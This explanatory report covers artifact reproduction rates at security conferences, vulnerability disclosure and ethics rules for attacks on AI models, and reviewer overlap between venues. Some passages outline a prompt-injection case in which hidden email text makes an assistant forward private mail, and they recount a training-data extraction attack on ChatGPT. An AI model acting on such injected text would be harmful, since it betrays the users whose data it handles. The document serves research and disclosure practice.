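*ReproDB*, an open platform, collects artifact evaluation results from security and systems conferences. Its security figures leave out CCS and SaTML and don't separate machine learning from other topics. The table uses figures from its *USENIX Security* and *Security Conferences* pages, and adds the 2026 figures for IEEE Security and Privacy from that symposium's *Results* page.

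| Programme | Artifacts | Functional | Reproduced | Reproduced as share of artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 | 70% |
| USENIX Security 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 | 38% |
| NDSS 2025 | 63 | 59 | 45 | 71% |
| NDSS 2026 | 114 | 97 | 70 | 61% |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2026 | 56 | 46 | 37 | 66% |

At USENIX Security, the share of artifacts with reproduced results fell from 70% in 2024 to 38% in 2025, although the number rose by half. The share fell because the conference made the availability check compulsory in 2025 but kept the function and reproduction checks optional, according to its *Submission instructions* for that year. The 142 artifacts in 2024 were submitted voluntarily, while the 394 in 2025 included many whose authors only had to show that the files were public. The remaining 62% in 2025 therefore includes artifacts that were never submitted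 for a reproduction check as well as those that failed one.

Dividing by accepted papers removes much of this effect. At USENIX Security 2025, 34% of the 438 papers had a reproduced result, compared with 26% (70 of 265) at NDSS 2026. As a share of artifacts, NDSS had the higher rate, 61% against 38%. Neither figure measures the quality of the research, since authors at both conferences could decline the reproduction check.

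The same calculation for USENIX Security 2024 needs a confirmed total of accepted papers. Its 99 reproduced results would equal 34%, the 2025 figure, only if the conference had accepted about 290 papers.

Looking only at artifacts that the committee found functional also limits the effect. Of these artifacts, the committees reproduced results from 79% at USENIX Security in 2024 and 74% in 2025, 72% at NDSS in 2026, and 80% at IEEE Security and Privacy in 2026. These shares are much closer together, but they are still imperfect because some authors may have wanted only the functional badge.

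The compulsory check achieved its main purpose. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* describes open-science mandates as the strongest influence on participation, which more than doubled in a year at USENIX Security. That fits the earlier finding that voluntary committees had not noticeably increased code sharing.

A badge is also a poor guide to how easily another team can build on the work. The Information Sciences Institute's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* (2026) examines 97 artifacts with "reproduced" badges from two smaller conferences, PETS and ACSAC, and reports significant room for improvement. This matters for defences because anyone designing an adaptive attack first has to get the defence running.

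Reproduction also does not correct a weak experiment. Olszewski and colleagues point out that errors in the code carry over when someone else runs it. In the invented example, a committee could run the document filter on the same 200 old prompts, get 2% again and award every badge, even though an adaptive attacker would get through in 85 of 100 tasks.

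## Disclosure rules, and how people and policies move between venues

An attack paper can harm people who use the system it describes. Security researchers usually limit that harm through coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the vendor, give the vendor time to fix it, commonly 90 days, and then publish. This works well when one vendor controls the product and can send every user a fix.

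### Why machine learning fits the practice poorly

Suppose a company sells an email assistant built on another company's language model, and a researcher finds that hidden text in a message can make the assistant forward private mail. The model's developer could train the model to resist such text. The assistant's maker could require the user's permission before mail is forwarded, and an email provider could filter suspicious messages, so each can reasonably expect the others to act.

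The same hidden text may also work on models from several other developers. Some of these developers publish their models' parameters and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Even a vendor that wants to fix a flaw may be unable to fix it completely. A programmer can usually correct the faulty lines in ordinary software, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand. More training may make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out, and a filter that blocks the reported text may miss a reworded version. The researcher then has no obvious safe date to publish.

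Many laboratory attacks have the opposite problem. If researchers fool an image classifier that no product uses, they have no vendor to notify.

### What each venue requires

| Venue | When authors have to tell vendors | Ethics statement |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2026 and 2027 | By the rebuttal deadline | Compulsory |
| USENIX Security 2026 | On discovery, unless they can justify a delay | Compulsory |
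| USENIX Security 2027 | No date in the call, which refers authors to the 2026 guidelines | Strongly encouraged |
| CCS 2026 | Same policy as USENIX Security 2026 | Compulsory if the work raises ethical concerns |
| NDSS 2027 | No date, but a report or plan for high-impact flaws | Optional |
| SaTML 2025 | No duty, but they may do so during review | Not in the call |
| NeurIPS | No date | Questions in the checklist |
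| ICML | No date | Statement on the work's wider impact |

IEEE Security and Privacy has the clearest disclosure deadline. It strongly recommends that authors notify vendors before submitting. Authors who have not done so must explain why and describe their plan to disclose, then notify the vendors by the rebuttal deadline. The chairs grant longer delays only in exceptional cases. The symposium has no conditional acceptance, so reviewers can treat missing disclosure as a reason to reject.

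In the second cycle for 2026, papers were due on 13 November 2025 and rebuttals on 17 February 2026, 96 days later. In the first cycle the gap was 81 days. These periods limit how long authors can wait to tell vendors about a flaw, and vendors may get less time to respond. A vendor first told on 17 February had 59 days before final papers were due on 17 April, compared with 53 days in the first cycle, and IEEE publishes papers soon after it receives them. Authors who want to give a vendor the customary 90 days therefore have to notify it well before the rebuttal deadline.

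USENIX's 2026 guidelines instead expect researchers, by default, to disclose a flaw as soon as they discover it, because an attacker could find it independently while they wait. Authors who want to wait must show that the delay serves users or the public. USENIX may reject a paper if its authors have neither notified the vendor before submission nor given a convincing ethical argument for waiting. Authors must also say whom they told and what happened.

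The guidelines partly address the problem of many vendors. When a flaw is widespread or a fix involves many organisations, researchers may do better to go through a coordinator, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), than to contact dozens of companies themselves. A coordinator can bring the affected parties together, but it cannot provide a fix if none is known.

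Authors in the first 2026 cycle could also ask USENIX to hold back a paper until the symposium opened on 12 August, almost seven months after final papers were due on 15 January. That delay could help a vendor who needs to retrain a model, but it would help less with a weakness that every current model shares.

For 2026, USENIX required every paper to have an ethics appendix of up to one page. By default, authors had to identify everyone the research might affect, including the research team and society, and explain the possible harms, what they did to reduce them, and why they went ahead. Approval from a university ethics board was not enough, because these boards may not understand security research. The guidelines state that the right decision is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it.

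Several examples in the guidelines apply directly to attacks on models. Researchers who test a live service through its API, the interface that lets other programs use it, have to consider the provider's costs and the effects on other customers. A poisoning experiment on a live service could corrupt the system for all its users. Hateful material can distress the researchers who read it, and a jailbreak study may involve reading thousands of harmful answers. USENIX asks teams to explain how they protected their members and to make sure junior researchers can decide for themselves whether to take part.

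USENIX made the ethics appendix voluntary for 2027 but still strongly encourages it. It expects most papers to use established methods that need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission, and USENIX can reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX encourages authors to consult the 2026 guidelines, but the 2027 call does not repeat the duty to disclose vulnerabilities on discovery, so it is less clear how strictly reviewers will enforce that duty.

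ACM CCS 2026 follows the USENIX 2026 ethics policy, but requires an ethics section only from papers that raise concerns, such as those that analyse real-world vulnerabilities or use people's data. Authors who are unsure should include one. An attack on a commercial chatbot would clearly need one, while an attack on an image classifier in a laboratory might not.

The NDSS Symposium asks authors who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability to describe how they disclosed it, or at least how they plan to. It sets no deadline and does not define "high-impact". Like IEEE Security and Privacy, it has a group of committee members who check papers that reviewers flag on ethical grounds.

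For SaTML 2025, IEEE made clear that authors could notify vendors while their paper was under review, but did not require disclosure. Reviewers at these conferences do not know who wrote a paper, so authors might otherwise worry that contacting a company would break the anonymity rules. IEEE Security and Privacy gives more detailed guidance on anonymity, telling authors to leave full CVE identifiers (the public catalogue numbers for known flaws) out of their submissions because a reader could use one to look up who reported the flaw.

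NeurIPS and ICML ask about a broader range of harms, including biased hiring tools and fake images as well as attacks. The NeurIPS checklist includes questions on the work's effects on society and on safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. ICML has authors write a short statement about the wider impact of their work. Neither conference sets a deadline for notifying vendors.

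The attack on an online marketplace's advert filter, described earlier, shows how much the disclosure rules differ. If the researchers got past three companies' filters, the USENIX Security 2026 guidelines would have them notify each company as soon as its filter failed. At IEEE Security and Privacy they could submit first, provided they explained the delay and notified all three companies by the rebuttal deadline. At NDSS they would have to decide whether the flaw is high-impact, which it probably is because it lets through adverts for counterfeit medicine.

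### One disclosure, from discovery to publication

In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including personal details. According to their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, they discovered the flaw on 11 July, notified OpenAI on 30 August, and published 90 days later, on 28 November. They also sent early drafts to the makers of openly available models they had studied.

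OpenAI could block this kind of request, and in early December the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was refusing such requests and warning users that they might break its terms. But the researchers distinguished between stopping one exploit and fixing the underlying weakness, which was that the model had memorised parts of its training data. A filter leaves the memorised text in the model, so another request might still recover it.

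Whether the fifty days between discovery and notification were acceptable also depends on when a conference starts counting. Under the later USENIX guidelines, the researchers would have had to justify the delay, for instance by explaining that they needed time to confirm that the text came from the training data. IEEE Security and Privacy would have accepted it without question if they had notified OpenAI before submitting. Neither conference received the paper's final version, which appeared at ICLR in 2025. Researchers evidently follow computer-security customs even when they publish at a machine-learning conference.

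### Withholding attack code

The case for keeping artifacts private is strongest when people could use them immediately. Using a file of working jailbreak prompts takes no technical skill, and a program that generates new ones could keep working after a vendor has blocked every prompt in the paper. Publishing either before a defence exists mainly helps people who could not have built it themselves.

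Secrecy also has drawbacks. Other researchers cannot check a result if they cannot run the attack, and people building defences need strong attacks to test them against. A skilled attacker may rebuild the method from the paper's description anyway, so withholding the code can slow honest researchers more than determined criminals. Many weaknesses in models have no complete fix, so code promised for release "once the problem is solved" may never be released.

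How long to wait before releasing an artifact therefore depends on how much it would help an attacker who already has the paper. Code for computing gradients adds little if the attacker can read the formula, while a tested list of prompts against a popular chatbot adds a great deal. A team can often release the general method and its measurements while keeping back the examples that work on live products.

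USENIX and CCS allow this kind of compromise. In 2026, USENIX let authors withhold an attack if someone might misuse it before defences were in place. For 2027, it asks that, if at all possible, authors give reviewers even the artifacts that will stay private, and mark them as private. Reviewers can then check the evidence without the attack becoming public.

CCS accepts disclosure concerns and the danger of early release as reasons for withholding an artifact, and encourages authors to provide a partial, synthetic or redacted version. If authors give no convincing reason, CCS may reject the paper if reviewers cannot assess its central claim without the missing artifact. CCS considers it a serious ethical violation for reviewers to use submitted artifacts for anything other than review, and may remove them from the committee or ban them from future submissions.

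IEEE Security and Privacy and NDSS have less need for exceptions because sharing is voluntary. Their authors can withhold attack code by not submitting it, and NeurIPS authors can do so by answering "no" in the checklist. Voluntary sharing keeps dangerous material private just as well, but it also lets authors withhold harmless code without explaining why.

### People who work at both kinds of conference

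Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel co-wrote the 2016 IEEE Security and Privacy paper on defensive distillation, a defence that Carlini and Wagner broke, years before they started SaTML. A paper by Papernot and other colleagues on protecting private training data won a best-paper award at ICLR in 2017. Papernot (2022), in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, named McDaniel as his programme co-chair for the first SaTML. According to IEEE, Papernot and Michelle Mazurek of the University of Maryland are the two programme chairs of IEEE Security and Privacy 2027.

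Konrad Rieck, who leads a machine-learning and security group in Berlin, chaired the SaTML 2026 programme with Rachel Cummings of Columbia University (BIFOLD, *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*, 2026). He also served on the USENIX Security 2026 committee and the network-security committee of CCS 2026. His co-authors on "Dos and Don'ts" included Daniel Arp, Lorenzo Cavallaro and Fabio Pierazzi.

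Arp, Cavallaro and Pierazzi took that work on flawed evaluations to SaTML in 2026. With other colleagues, they identified five new factors that affect how far readers can trust tests of Android malware detectors, and proposed a better way to assemble the data. Pierazzi was on the USENIX Security 2026 committee and is on the IEEE Security and Privacy 2027 committee. He is probably also a chair of the CCS 2026 machine-learning track. ACM CCS's *Program Committee* lists a chair from University College London, which USENIX listed as his affiliation for 2026, but the shared affiliation does not confirm that he is the chair.

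Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari started in machine learning. He and two colleagues published an early poisoning attack at ICML in 2012, and the paper won the conference's Test of Time Award ten years later. He has regularly served on the committees of ICML and USENIX Security, according to the University of Cagliari's *Battista Biggio*. He has also been an area chair, who oversees other reviewers, for NeurIPS and IEEE Security and Privacy, according to RAID 2025's *Full Program*.

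At USENIX Security in 2019, Biggio and his co-authors published a study of why an attack designed for one model often works on another. Two of those co-authors, Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru of Northeastern University, are helping to run IEEE Security and Privacy 2026, which puts specialists in attacks on machine learning in charge of a conference that covers all of computer security. AIScholar's *2026 47th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* lists Oprea as general chair and Nita-Rotaru as a programme chair.

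Less senior researchers also move between venues. Vera Rimmer lists service on the committees of SaTML (2024, 2025 and 2026), CCS (2024) and USENIX Security (2025). She is also on the committee for IEEE Security and Privacy 2027.

Security conferences share many reviewers. At least 30 members of the CCS 2026 machine-learning committee were also on the USENIX Security 2026 committee. A paper that USENIX Security rejects may therefore get some of the same reviewers at CCS, and a reviewer who found its threat model unrealistic the first time is unlikely to change their mind. This count does not measure how many authors publish at both security and machine-learning conferences, which would require comparing the author lists in their proceedings.

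### Policies that move with them

IEEE states that the generative AI policy for its 2027 symposium, a general security conference, is based on the one created by the more specialised SaTML 2026. Authors may use or study generative AI, but they must consider that decision carefully, disclose it and give their reasons. If they break the rules, IEEE can reject the paper without further review, and the chairs can ban all of its authors from submitting for more than a year.

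Under this wording, authors who study generative AI have to complete the disclosure field even if they wrote every word of the paper themselves. A team that attacks a chatbot therefore has to explain why it chose to study one, unlike a team that attacks an image classifier.

SaTML had itself adapted its 2025 rule on language models from the NeurIPS 2024 call. That more relaxed rule encouraged authors to use any suitable tool, as long as they described their methods fully and took responsibility for the content. SaTML's 2025 and 2026 policies may be related, but the acknowledgements show only that SaTML 2025 borrowed from NeurIPS 2024 and that IEEE Security and Privacy 2027 borrowed from SaTML 2026.

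CCS also adopted the USENIX ethics policy. USENIX has suggested that authors consult IEEE Security and Privacy's 2023 policy on financial conflicts when deciding which interests to declare.

Similar wording suggests that other policies also moved between venues. CCS 2026 and USENIX Security 2027 both expect authors to have reviewed AI-generated content "as if they had written it themselves" and promise to treat artifacts "with the same strict confidentiality as the manuscript". CCS also tried a three-day extension for uploading artifacts in spring 2026, and USENIX introduced one for its next edition. CCS used all three first, so USENIX probably borrowed them, though neither organisation says so. CCS may have borrowed the threat-model wording that the two conferences share from USENIX, which opened its 2026 submissions several months earlier.

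Shared committee members are a plausible explanation. Giovanni Apruzzese, who led the study of unrealistic threat models published at SaTML in 2023, was a vice co-chair of the USENIX Security 2026 programme and a member of the CCS machine-learning committee that year. Neil Gong of Duke University held the same two positions. Either could have carried ideas between the conferences, but serving on a committee doesn't show that they wrote its rules. The same is true of Papernot, who sits on SaTML's steering committee and co-chairs the symposium that adopted its AI policy.
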